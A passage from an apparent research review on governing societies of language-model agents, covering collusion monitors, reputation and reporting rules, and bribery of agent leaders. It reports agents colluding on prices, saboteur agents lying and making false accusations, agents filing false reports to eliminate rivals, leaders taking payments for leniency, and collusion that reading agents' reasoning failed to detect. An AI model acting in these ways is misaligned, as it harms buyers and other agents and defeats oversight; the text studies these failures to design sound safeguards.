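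The ungoverned firms may not have been overcharging. Their total profit of 79,829 equals about 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. The researchers don't state how many rounds a run lasted, but one published notice comes from round 25. If runs ended there, the ungoverned firms earned about 11% more than competitive firms would have, but if runs lasted 28 rounds or more, they earned less. The GPT-5 Mini firm that lost a full round's profit had earned 1,442, just below the competitive 1,444, and its rival was in good standing at the time. The experiment shows that enforcement made firms specialise less, but it doesn't show that buyers paid less.

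False alarms also weaken the deterrent. Dividing the market completely raises a firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800, and a fine of 35% takes away 630. If the monitor never fined competing firms, it would have to fine firms that divided the market in at least 56% of rounds to make division unprofitable. If it also fined competing firms in 10% of rounds, that minimum would rise to 64%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep false alarms rare, but every firm in their experiment was a language model whose intentions nobody knew. Running the monitor on scripted firms that always choose the competitive quantities would measure the false-alarm rate.

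Real markets would make this harder, because the competitive benchmark depends on each firm's costs and on demand. A firm might specialise because it has a better factory, and a regulator who doesn't know its costs could mistake this for collusion. Penalties can hurt buyers too, because suspending one of the two firms lets the other act as a monopolist. Given its limit of 100 units, the remaining firm's most profitable prices would be 72.50 and 77.50, well above the competitive 63.33.

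Reading the agents' reasoning can also fail to detect collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it price more or less collusively. Its profits ranged from almost competitive to 78% of the way to monopoly, but the likelihood of collusion that another model estimated from its written reasoning stayed between 32% and 34%. The position paper therefore recommends testing agents' behaviour before they are allowed to make market decisions. Tran and Yu's method of forcing an agent to cheat would suit such tests, because it shows how rivals respond to a price cut that might never happen in normal trading.

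### Who can see the record

Another way to weaken a cartel is to make cheating harder for its members to see. Keppo and colleagues show how this works when firms use grim trigger. If a firm notices its rival's cheating with probability ρ, the continuation probability needed to deter cheating in the two-product market becomes

200/(200 + 356ρ).

This is 0.36 if the firm always notices, but 0.69 if it notices only one time in four.

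In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents that could see each other's past prices charged 22% more than the competitive price. When one agent could see only its own history, their average markup over that price fell to 7%. With GPT-5-mini, the same change reduced the markup only from 57% to 42%, so restricting data weakened collusion without ending it. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices tended to keep its own steady, and the rival learned to undercut it.

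Regulators already use this approach. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, targeted the use of competitors' non-public data. In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved a settlement of nearly $360 million in a separate case brought by renters.

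A monitor needs detailed records to detect collusion, but the firms it watches don't need to see all of them. In *Institutional AI*, the agents saw each other's current status and up to 30 rounds of market history, including prices and market shares. Giving the complete record only to the monitor might weaken collusion before any fine is necessary. But hiding records would also hurt cooperation that benefits others, because buyers need them to avoid cheats and contributors need them to fine free riders.

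The monitor's record doesn't show which kind of cooperation deserves protection. If the agents in Gupta and colleagues' fishing experiment all cut back together to protect the stock and then caught similar amounts, their record could look much like that of a cartel restricting output, and the Oracle's first two signals could flag them. A fisheries manager could use the same log of catches to enforce the limit, or a competition authority could use it to break the limit, so whoever writes the monitor's rules has to decide whether to put protecting the fish or protecting buyers first.

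## Reputation and punishment when some agents are hostile

Most of the agents discussed so far were selfish, so the threat of a large enough loss could persuade them to cooperate. A hostile agent may defect no matter what it loses, or falsely accuse honest rivals to get them punished. Fines can't deter an agent that will defect anyway, so others have to avoid it or make its defections impossible. Harsher enforcement also makes false accusations more damaging.

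### A market that fills up with defectors

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a barter market of eighteen agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can make one of three goods. It loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one of each of the other goods nets 4 points. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to maximise their own totals and told them they owed the others nothing.

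An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods without handing over its own. It can trade only with its seven to nine neighbours, and it gains little by waiting because stored goods spoil. Agents can message their neighbours privately or broadcast to the whole market. They also see a lifetime summary of their dealings with each past partner and the details of the last five rounds.

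Each run lasted 200 rounds. After round 50, Ng and Shen added four simple programs that cheated in every trade. They added four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, which made 16 of the 34 agents defectors. One condition had only communication, and each of the others added one arrangement to that. The table gives the average points per honest agent, summed over the rounds.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
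|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes a trade if both sides hand it over | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring | Agents see reputation scores and can change their trade links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Outside governance | A monitor warns, fines and suspends agents under fixed rules | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents can sign contracts with a 6-point penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
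| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | For a 1-point fee, an adjudicator can fine a defector 5 points and give the victim 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, with one model, so chance may explain much of this ranking. In a later run, they replaced the simple defectors under mediation with language-model agents told to sabotage the market, and honest agents' total rose from 1,556 to 1,773. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs accidentally gave honest agents more opportunities to trade. But if the 217-point rise came from chance, chance could also explain the smaller gap between mediation and rewiring.

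The totals also reflect more than resistance to defectors, because large gaps between the arrangements had opened before any defectors arrived. Between the first and last fifty rounds, honest agents' earnings rose by 13% with mediation and 6% with contracts. They hardly changed with rewiring or governance, and fell by 8% to 15% under the other four arrangements.

Ng and Shen attribute mediation's success to its safety and simplicity, since delegating a trade takes one step and costs nothing. Agents sent 57.8% of their trades through the mediator, and no agent defected in the rest. They think the option of mediation deterred cheating in direct trades. But nothing can deter a program that always cheats, so honest agents probably also learned not to deal with these programs directly.

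Contracts took several steps to arrange and added nothing when both partners would have delivered anyway. Agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 contracts, let another 725 expire, and breached 708 of the 3,330 that came due. The penalty was also the same for every trade, so it deterred large breaches less than small ones. Tewolde and colleagues had found that contracts and mediation worked best, but in simpler games without deliberate saboteurs.

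Ng and Shen attribute the poor results with costly sanctions to agents leaving the punishing to others, and those with complaints to the filing fee and the 2-point fine for an invalid complaint. These reasons don't explain why results were poor before the defectors arrived. If agents had just ignored the option to punish, they should have earned about as much in the first fifty rounds as they did with communication alone, which was 318 points. Instead they earned 189 with sanctions and 206 with complaints. They may have wasted points punishing one another, or traded less for fear of punishment.

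The three arrangements that beat communication alone can all keep a defector away from honest traders or stop it from cheating them. A mediator prevents cheating in the trades it handles, neighbours can cut their links to a cheat, and the monitor can suspend a cheat for three rounds. All three work even on programs that don't respond to losses.

### Why the reputation score added little

Under global reputation, the software updated an agent's score after each trade:

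new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for a successful trade and 0 for a defection. Every agent starts with a perfect score of 1.

If an agent with a perfect score begins to cheat in every trade, its score falls to 0.90 after one defection, 0.73 after three, 0.59 after five and 0.35 after ten. The score drops below one half only after the seventh defection, so an agent with seven neighbours could cheat each of them once while its score was still above one half. An agent that cheats in every tenth trade can keep its score between about 0.85 and 0.94 indefinitely.

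If the latest trade had a weight of 0.3, two defections would bring a perfect score below one half, but a single mistaken entry would also lower an honest agent's score by 0.3.

The formula also gives a newcomer the same perfect score as an agent with a thousand honest trades. The scores were therefore most misleading just after Ng and Shen added new defectors, when honest agents had no experience of them. Agents could see how many trades each agent had made, which might have given them reason to distrust a newcomer's score.

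Cairn, a shared rating system for agents and the tools they use, avoids this problem (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*). An unrated agent starts with a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, and one fully negative rating lowers the score only to 0.46. Each rating loses half its weight every three days, so old good ratings don't protect an agent for long after it starts behaving badly.

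Ng and Shen don't explain why global reputation ranked below communication alone, but one likely reason is that the agents already had better information. According to *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, indirect reciprocity becomes useful when people have too many partners to remember how each one behaved. Ng and Shen's agents had only a few neighbours, a complete summary of their own dealings with them, and public warnings about the other agents. The warnings may have been incomplete, because a victim who broadcasts one risks retaliation.

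The rewiring condition, which Ng and Shen modelled on the network of Ren and colleagues, also showed agents the scores and came second. A score may be more useful for choosing new partners than for judging familiar ones. But part of global reputation's shortfall arose in the first fifty rounds, when there were no added defectors to identify, so chance may better explain some of it.

### Claims about acts and claims about motives

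Ng and Shen then tried to break mediation with language-model saboteurs, testing six versions of the saboteurs' instructions. The saboteurs still cheated in every trade but could now also lie to honest agents. The first version backfired, as described above, and the next four reduced honest agents' total by 2% to 7%.

The sixth attack reduced it by 13.3%, to 1,350. It combined insincere trade offers with messages that cited real trades and accused one of the traders of bad motives. In the fifty rounds after the saboteurs first arrived, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, from 1,912 to 1,367. Because the attack combined two methods, it isn't clear how much of this the accusations caused.

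Agents could check the public ledger of trades to see whether someone had cheated. But they couldn't use it to check whether a partner was secretly favouring somebody else or planning to cheat later. Accusing a partner of either was more believable when the accusation included an accurate detail, even though the detail wasn't evidence for it.

Agents can protect themselves by acting only on the part of an accusation that the ledger confirms. They will then fail to act on some correct suspicions, because a trader who has decided to cheat next week has the same record today as one who will stay honest.

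Ng and Shen call mediation robust because honest agents still earned positive amounts under the strongest attack. That is a weak standard, because honest agents also earned positive amounts against simple defectors under costly sanctions, the worst arrangement. Ng and Shen tested only mediation against the saboteurs, so rewiring or governance might have done just as well.

### Reporting rivals to get rid of them

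Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied agents that misuse enforcement itself. They built three simulated settings, each lasting fifteen rounds:

- **Marketing:** Agents write posts promoting products, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbots:** Pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and forbid harmful content and privacy violations.
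- **Fishing:** Up to twenty agents share a lake with 3,000 fish, under rules based on a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Each can take up to 100 fish a round, so twenty agents taking the maximum would destroy the stock in two rounds.

Half the agents in each population were bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They prompted others to win at all costs, and some of these prompts also suggested misusing reports or openly told the agents to do so. The good agents were copies of the same model, either trained on good advice and secure code or prompted to be friendly.

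Any agent could report another for breaking a rule. In the simplest version, one report removed the accused, who then earned nothing for the rest of the run. The trained bad agents filed far more false reports than good agents in the marketing and chatbot settings, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that reporting competitors would help eliminate them, although they hadn't been trained to do this. Ye and Steinhardt saw the same false reporting with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

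In the fishing setting, the trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting also served these agents' interests, because the rivals most worth removing from a lake are those who take too many fish. In the marketing setting, removing any rival frees up votes. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

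Selfish agents can make useful reports, because an enforcer that can check whether the reported act broke a rule doesn't need to know why the agent reported it.

### From a report to a penalty

Ye and Steinhardt tested four ways of handling reports more carefully. In the first, called Checked, a small language model verifies reports. It reads the rules, the reporter's reason and what the accused did in the last three rounds, but not the accused's private reasoning. It removes the accused only if it finds a clear violation. If it rejects the report, the reporter loses nothing and can file another in the next round.

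Backfire removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This quickly removes agents that file many false reports, but it can also remove an honest agent after a single mistake.

RepVote gives each agent a reputation for accurate reporting, separate from how well it follows the other rules. If the verifier has upheld *v* of its reports and rejected *f*, its reputation is

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

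A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. When agents report someone, the reporters' reputations are added together, and the verifier runs a check once the sum reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check by itself, while agents with worse records need others to join them. After the check, the reporters' reputations change and the sum returns to zero.

Under RepVote, a dishonest agent can maintain its reputation by mixing false reports with accurate ones. EscRepVote prevents this with penalties that are asymmetric, because a false report counts for more than an accurate one, and that escalate with each offence. The first false report counts as 3 in the formula, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on. This changes an agent's reputation to

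(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + 3*f*(*f* + 1)/2).

The table shows the reputation of an agent that has filed only false reports and how many accurate reports it would need to get back to 2/3.

| False reports | RepVote reputation | Accurate reports needed | EscRepVote reputation | Accurate reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
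| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Under RepVote, an agent that files 300 reports could still trigger a check alone if up to 100 of them were false. If every false report counted as three, without escalation, the limit would be 42. Under EscRepVote the limit would be nine, unless the agent could return under a new name.

A false report removes an innocent agent only if the verifier wrongly upholds it. If the verifier upheld one false report in ten, 100 false reports would remove about ten innocent agents, and nine false reports would remove about one.

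### Which rule worked best

Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by how well it removed agents that had broken the rules while sparing those that hadn't. A rule that scores 1 does no better than removing agents at random. They tested every rule against four kinds of bad agent in each of the three settings, and ran each of these twelve tests eight times. The first three columns of results are for the trained bad agents, and the last two cover all twelve tests.

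| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Average of 12 | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 1.36 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 2.17 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 2.58 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 2.76 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote was the most consistent, finishing first or second in eleven tests. Backfire won five tests to EscRepVote's four and had the higher average, but all five wins came against agents whose prompts mentioned misusing reports. Those agents often got themselves removed by filing false reports. Backfire did worse than chance against the trained bad agents in the chatbot setting, so EscRepVote is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

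Accumulating evidence helped because a single rejected report could be either a mistake or deliberate abuse. Under EscRepVote, a false report only reduces the reporter's influence, so honest agents can make an occasional mistake without losing their place. Bad agents lose their places when others report them accurately. Ignoring unreliable reporters also saved money, since EscRepVote used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight of the twelve tests.

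The evidence for the exact size of the penalty is weaker. In nine of the tests, Ye and Steinhardt also tried starting the escalation at 1, 5 or 7 instead of 3. Starting at 3 gave the best result in six of the nine, and starting at 1 never did. But each test had only four runs, and the results varied erratically as the penalty grew.

Over a longer period, EscRepVote could also leave honest reporters with little influence. Suppose the verifier rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports because either the agent or the verifier made a mistake. After thirty reports the agent's reputation is 0.60, too low to trigger a check alone, and after a hundred it is 0.36. Any steady error rate eventually drives the agent's reputation towards zero. Giving old errors less weight over time, as Cairn does with old ratings, would help honest reporters recover, but also liars who are willing to wait.

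### When the verifier doesn't know the truth

These results depend on language models both to enforce the rules and to measure violations. A 0.6-billion-parameter model checked the reports, and a larger one, GPT-5 mini, later labeled which agents had broken the rules. Ye and Steinhardt compared GPT-5 mini's labels with those of the stronger GPT-5.4. The two models agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, but GPT-5 mini missed 20% to 24% of the violators that GPT-5.4 found. Some reports that the study counted as false may therefore have been accurate. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test agents that try to manipulate the model that checked reports directly.

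Even a verifier that reads the record perfectly can't settle every accusation about an act. It can see that a post calls a jacket waterproof, but not whether the jacket leaks. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reputation penalty for marketplaces that see only customers' complaints. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so a penalty proportional to complaints also harms honest sellers. Suppose 5% of an honest seller's customers complain by mistake. If the seller's reputation falls by the complaint rate each round and regains a fifth of the amount it was below 1 at the start of the round, it will settle at 0.75 instead of 1.

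Yang and colleagues' rule ignores complaints up to a tolerance, about 7.5% in their simulations, so this seller would regain a full reputation. Above the tolerance, the rule punishes highly rated sellers more for each complaint, because buyers check those sellers' claims less carefully. The platform can estimate the tolerance from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. The tolerance protects sellers from customers' mistakes, but an organised campaign of false complaints could still push an honest seller over it.

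Chard and colleagues simulated such a campaign against Cairn's score, using agents that gave everyone else the lowest possible rating. These agents discredited almost no honest agents while they were in the minority, but nearly all of them as their numbers approached half the population. An honest agent's average rating is roughly the share of raters who are honest, so if a score below 0.5 marks an agent as bad, honest agents are marked as bad when 60% of raters lie but not when 40% do.

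Half the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments were bad, yet EscRepVote beat random removal in every test because the verifier's evidence didn't come from the agents. When Zhu and colleagues exposed agents to two colluding liars, the agents could likewise check the gossip against their own encounters. A system that relies only on ratings has no such independent evidence.

Avoiding badly rated agents also limits what others can learn about them. In another of Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents that chose partners at random identified liars almost perfectly. When they dealt only with agents scoring above a cutoff, they identified hardly any, because they stopped gathering evidence about agents below it. Occasionally giving a poorly rated agent a low-risk task would keep its record up to date and let it earn back its reputation if it had reformed or been falsely accused.

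## Leaders who accept payments, and whether disclosure helps

When one leader can fine free riders, contributors no longer need to wait for one another to punish them. But a free rider can then pay the leader not to impose the fine, much as a cheat could bribe the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model to hide an unpaid judgment.

Suppose each point in the common pool returns ρ points to every player, including the leader, and a member would contribute 10 points to avoid a fine. If the member keeps the 10 points instead, the member gains 10(1 − ρ) and the leader loses 10ρ. A payment *b* from the member to the leader leaves both better off if

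10ρ < *b* < 10(1 − ρ).

This is possible only when ρ is below one half. At ρ = 0.3, the leader needs more than 3 points and the member will pay up to 7. They could settle on 5 and each gain 2, while every other player loses 3. At ρ = 0.7, the leader would lose 7 points and the member would gain only 3, so even a selfish leader does better by insisting on the contribution. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes corruption in general as cooperation between a few people that undermines cooperation among many.

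### Bribery among people

In 2017, Muthukrishna and three colleagues published an experiment on payments to leaders, conducted with 274 people in Canada. Participants played in groups of four to seven and each received 10 points per round. Members could keep their points, contribute them to a pool or offer them to the leader. For each member, the leader could accept the offer, punish the member or do neither, so a member whose payment was accepted could not be punished. The instructions described the offers in neutral language.

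When members could offer leaders payments, average contributions fell by 25%, or about 1.4 points. Stronger leaders, whose punishments took away three times as much, were about twice as likely to accept payments. When the pool's returns were low, stronger leaders raised contributions if members could not offer payments and lowered them if members could.

By the calculation above, bribery shouldn't be worthwhile when returns are high, but it reduced contributions in that case too, probably because the software chose a new leader at random every round. Accepting a payment gave the leader points immediately. Members had already contributed when the leader decided whom to punish, so punishing could only affect later rounds, when someone else would probably be leader.

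The researchers then tried two kinds of disclosure. One showed members how much the leader had contributed. The other also showed every member's contribution and offer, without names, and how the leader had responded. The table gives the approximate effects in points, converted from the researchers' standardised estimates.

| Return per contributed point | Leader's power | Effect of allowing payments | Then showing the leader's contribution | Or showing everything |
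|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Weak | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | Strong | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.6 | Weak | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.6 | Strong | −1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

When returns were low, full disclosure recovered most of the loss under strong leaders but achieved nothing under weak ones, where showing only the leader's contribution made matters worse. Muthukrishna argues that this is because disclosure shows people what others normally do. If most leaders contribute little and accept payments, and nobody can force them to stop, members learn that contributing is foolish and, he writes, what a bribe costs.

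### Language models as leaders

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) adapted the game for language models and ran it 4,320 times. In each game, five copies of either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 played for 15 rounds, with one as leader throughout. Each player received 10 points per round, and each contributed point returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to everyone. The leader saw all contributions and could fine members up to a fixed total per round, which was three times as high in half of the games as in the other half. Fines did not directly reduce the leader's own points, but the fined points left the game.

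In a third of the games, the leader could only fine members. In another third, members could also offer points to the leader or to each other and attach a short private note. Unlike the leaders in the human game, this leader could accept a payment and still fine the member who made it. The remaining games added a scripted free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round.

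Every agent was prompted to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders had no other goal. Others were also responsible for maximising the group's combined earnings, and the rest had both goals and were told to put the group first if the two conflicted. The table shows the group's average earnings per round. In games marked "public", members saw everyone's past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. In the other games, they saw only their own results.

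| Model and leader's goal | Fines only, private | Fines only, public | Payments, private | Payments, public | Scripted payer, private | Scripted payer, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 92.5 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Luna, own and group | 84.8 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| Luna, group first | 97.2 | 98.3 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 83.3 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
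| Haiku, own and group | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Haiku, group first | 65.6 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

Without fines from the leader, a group would earn 50 points per round if nobody contributed, and an average of 125 across the three rates of return if everyone contributed everything.

Allowing payments lowered earnings in all Luna groups, by 5% to 8% in private groups and by 8% to 20% in public ones. The loss was larger in public groups partly because they had earned more when leaders could only fine. In Haiku groups, the loss was reliable only under leaders whose sole goal was their own earnings.

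### Leniency at a low price

Luna leaders fined free riders who had offered a payment much less than those who had not. In private games, the average fine fell from 7.7 points to 1.8 under leaders concerned only with their own earnings, and from 2.1 to 0.4 under those with both goals. It also fell from 2.3 to 0.7 under leaders told to put the group first, so that instruction did not remove the advantage of paying.

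Depending on the return, a free rider gains 7, 5 or 3 points by keeping all 10 points instead of contributing them. An average fine of 7.7 makes that unprofitable at all three returns. But a free rider who gives the leader 1 point and is fined 1.8 loses only 2.8, so free riding is still profitable at all three.

The leaders also accepted too little in return for leniency. If a fine would have made the member contribute everything, the leader gave up 3 to 7 points of its own by not imposing it. After a leader declined an offer in a private game, the member contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round. When leaders didn't punish offers, members usually kept paying and free riding.

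The gap in fines may overstate the effect of paying. Members chose when to make offers, and the averages combine games in which leaders had small and large budgets for fines. If members made more offers to leaders with small budgets, those leaders would have fined them less anyway. Randomly choosing which members make offers, among those who had contributed equally, would separate the effect of paying from the effect of the leader's budget.

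Bribery was also rare in private games. With the scripted payer present, ordinary Luna members offered the leader an average of 0.01 to 0.05 points per round. Offers had to be whole points, so members made an offer in at most one decision in twenty. Their contributions nevertheless fell by 21% under leaders with both goals and by 37% under those who put the group first. Most of that drop must have come from members who weren't paying the leader. They may have contributed less because their own shares of the pool had shrunk.

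### Fines of the wrong size

Haiku members hardly ever offered payments, and when they did, leaders usually fined them at least as heavily as other members. Their groups still did worse with payments available when the leader's only goal was its own earnings. In private games, these leaders increased their fines by 26%, members contributed 16% less, and the group earned 11.5% less.

Adding the scripted payer led Haiku leaders to fine even more. In private games, average fines rose by 64% and 45% under two of the three goals. The payer never reacted to fines and the other members couldn't see the fines, so the points taken from it were lost without deterring anyone. Baltaji and Varshney therefore distinguish the integrity of enforcement, which payments can corrupt, from its calibration, which means setting fines so that the added cooperation is worth more than the points lost.

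Fines can also be too small. Even when payments were impossible, Haiku groups earned 65.6 points under leaders told to put the group first, compared with 83.3 under leaders concerned only with their own earnings. Members contributed 2.1 points instead of 6.2. Every fine immediately lowers the group's total, so a leader trying to protect that total may fine too little to deter free riding. Luna's group-first leaders fined free riders who hadn't offered payment only 2.3 points on average, less than the 3 points a free rider gains even at the highest return. A better instruction would be to compare the points a fine removes with the contributions it is likely to bring in later.

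### When disclosure made things worse

Publishing the record did little harm by itself. When leaders could only fine, Luna groups earned 1% to 6% more with disclosure. When members could make payments but there was no scripted player, disclosure had no reliable effect in four of the six combinations of model and goal. In the other two, it lowered earnings by 7.3% in Luna groups whose leaders sought only their own earnings and raised them by 9.1% in Haiku groups whose leaders put the group first.

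With the scripted payer present, the effect was negative in five of the six.

| Leader's goal | Luna | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | −15.2% | −4.5% |
| Own and group earnings | −12.4% | −6.1% |
| Group first | −3.5%, within chance | −8.6% |

Some loss is unavoidable when a free rider replaces an ordinary member. If that member contributed *c* points, the group's earnings per player fall by (ρ − 1/5)*c*, because everyone loses ρ*c* and the free rider keeps *c*. With *c* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, that is 3 points per player. Baltaji and Varshney subtracted this amount from the total loss to see how much the others' reactions added. In private games, the extra loss was at most 9% of earnings, and Haiku's group-first leaders lost slightly less than the calculated amount. In public games, the extra loss was between 11% and 17% in all six combinations.

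Baltaji and Varshney attribute this to the record, which let members see a player contribute nothing, pay the leader and escape with a small fine. Members couldn't remove the leader or challenge its decisions, so they could respond only by changing their own contributions and payments. Luna members' contributions roughly halved under leaders with either of the first two goals, and their payments to leaders rose between 9-fold and 16-fold across the three goals, though from a very low starting point.

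This explanation fits Haiku less well, because its leaders generally did punish free riders. Members still contributed less under two of the three goals once they could see the scripted player. Seeing somebody contribute nothing may be enough to discourage others, even if that player is fined. The experiment can't separate these effects because disclosure revealed contributions, payments and fines together. Disclosing only the contributions in some games and only the leader's decisions in others would show which information makes members contribute less.

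### Giving members a vote

Elections might help if disclosure fails because members can't act on what they see. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested managers in a public goods game with five agents and 20 rounds. The manager saw every contribution, while the workers saw only the total. For each token spent, the manager could take three from a worker or give a worker three. In some groups, agents elected a manager every five rounds after hearing speeches and exchanging private messages.

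Single-model groups kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. The incumbent could vote for itself, while the other agents often split their votes among several challengers. In all four replacements, the role passed between Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Low turnover alone doesn't prove that the elections failed. A manager might behave well because it could lose the next vote. Mixed groups with elected managers were also cooperating almost all the time, so members had little reason to replace their managers. In a group of identical models, the challenger is a copy of the incumbent, so replacing the manager would change little. But the results give no sign that the threat of removal helped. In single-model groups, agents gained an average of about 295 tokens each under elected managers, 302 under permanent ones and 299 when the role rotated.

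Elections worked better when candidates differed in ways that voters could see. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) studied groups that shared a renewable resource. Candidates had personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, and each proposed a policy before the vote. Voters favoured group-minded candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. Across all settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders and 17% more than groups with permanent leaders.

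Elected leaders did better than permanent ones mainly because elections avoided bad leaders. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents prompted to be truthful, the average harvest was 179 under elected leaders, 221 under a permanent leader who cared about the group and 101 under a permanent competitive one. These leaders proposed policies and reported on the harvest but couldn't fine anyone, so the experiment doesn't test whether voters would remove a punisher who took bribes. Testing that in Baltaji and Varshney's public games would require an election with an honest candidate.

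Seyedin and colleagues also found some benefit from making punishment public. They measured how often agents' stated contributions differed substantially from what they gave. When everyone could see the manager's punishments and reasons, the rate was zero for Claude, GPT-4o and Grok. When punished agents weren't told who had punished them or why, the rates were 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%. Qwen Plus's rate was about 21% either way. The differences for the first three models are small and come from at most five runs per condition, but they are consistent with disclosure working better when it shows a manager punishing free riders than when it shows a manager sparing them.

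The study's evidence that managers themselves produced cooperation is weaker, because agents in the groups with managers could also talk to each other. Grok contributed something in 16% of decisions without a manager and 100% with one, but in a separate experiment it reached 95% through communication alone.

### Paying the punisher

A leader may punish too much if they earn money from punishing, or too little if they earn it from leniency. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee for the job, but not when they benefited from the punishments.

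Payments to punishers don't have to corrupt enforcement. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) presents an evolutionary model in which corrupt punishers defect while escaping punishment themselves. In this model, small payments from cooperators to punishers could destabilise corrupt societies and allow honest punishment to spread. It matters whether punishers are paid for protecting contributors or for sparing free riders.

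But a salary also makes the job worth competing for. When Seyedin and colleagues paid managers 5 extra tokens per round, three models that had never offered private deals began to do so, and the two that had already been offering them offered more.

| Model | Deal offers per 100 decisions, no salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
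| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Not all of these deals were corrupt. One message that the researchers counted as a deal only proposed that two agents each contribute 10 tokens. The parties kept only 18% of the deals that exchanged votes for rewards and could be followed to the end. Paying an appointed leader a flat salary would avoid vote buying, but the group would then need another way to remove a bad leader.

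### A rule against bribes and someone to tell

Dividing authority can also limit abuse. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), language models played institutions such as a treasury and a parliament under three forms of government. A separate model judged whether they broke rules or abused their power. Under the form with the most distributed authority and oversight, GPT-5 mini broke rules or abused its power in 30% of runs, compared with at least 75% under the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% of runs, compared with at least 40%.

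Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that failed nearly every time. Under the same distributed form of government, failure rates across the six models ranged from 10% to 100%, so a good structure didn't make up for an unsuitable model.

Models can also refuse improper offers when the rules are clear and they have a way to report the offers. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) had nine models estimate items in a company's accounts on behalf of a human auditor. The company's finance chief then disputed the estimate without new evidence and, in some trials, hinted that the auditor might get a job at the company. The models referred the matter to someone more senior at the audit firm in 611 of 742 trials with this hint, compared with 40 of 742 trials with an irrelevant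 remark of similar length.

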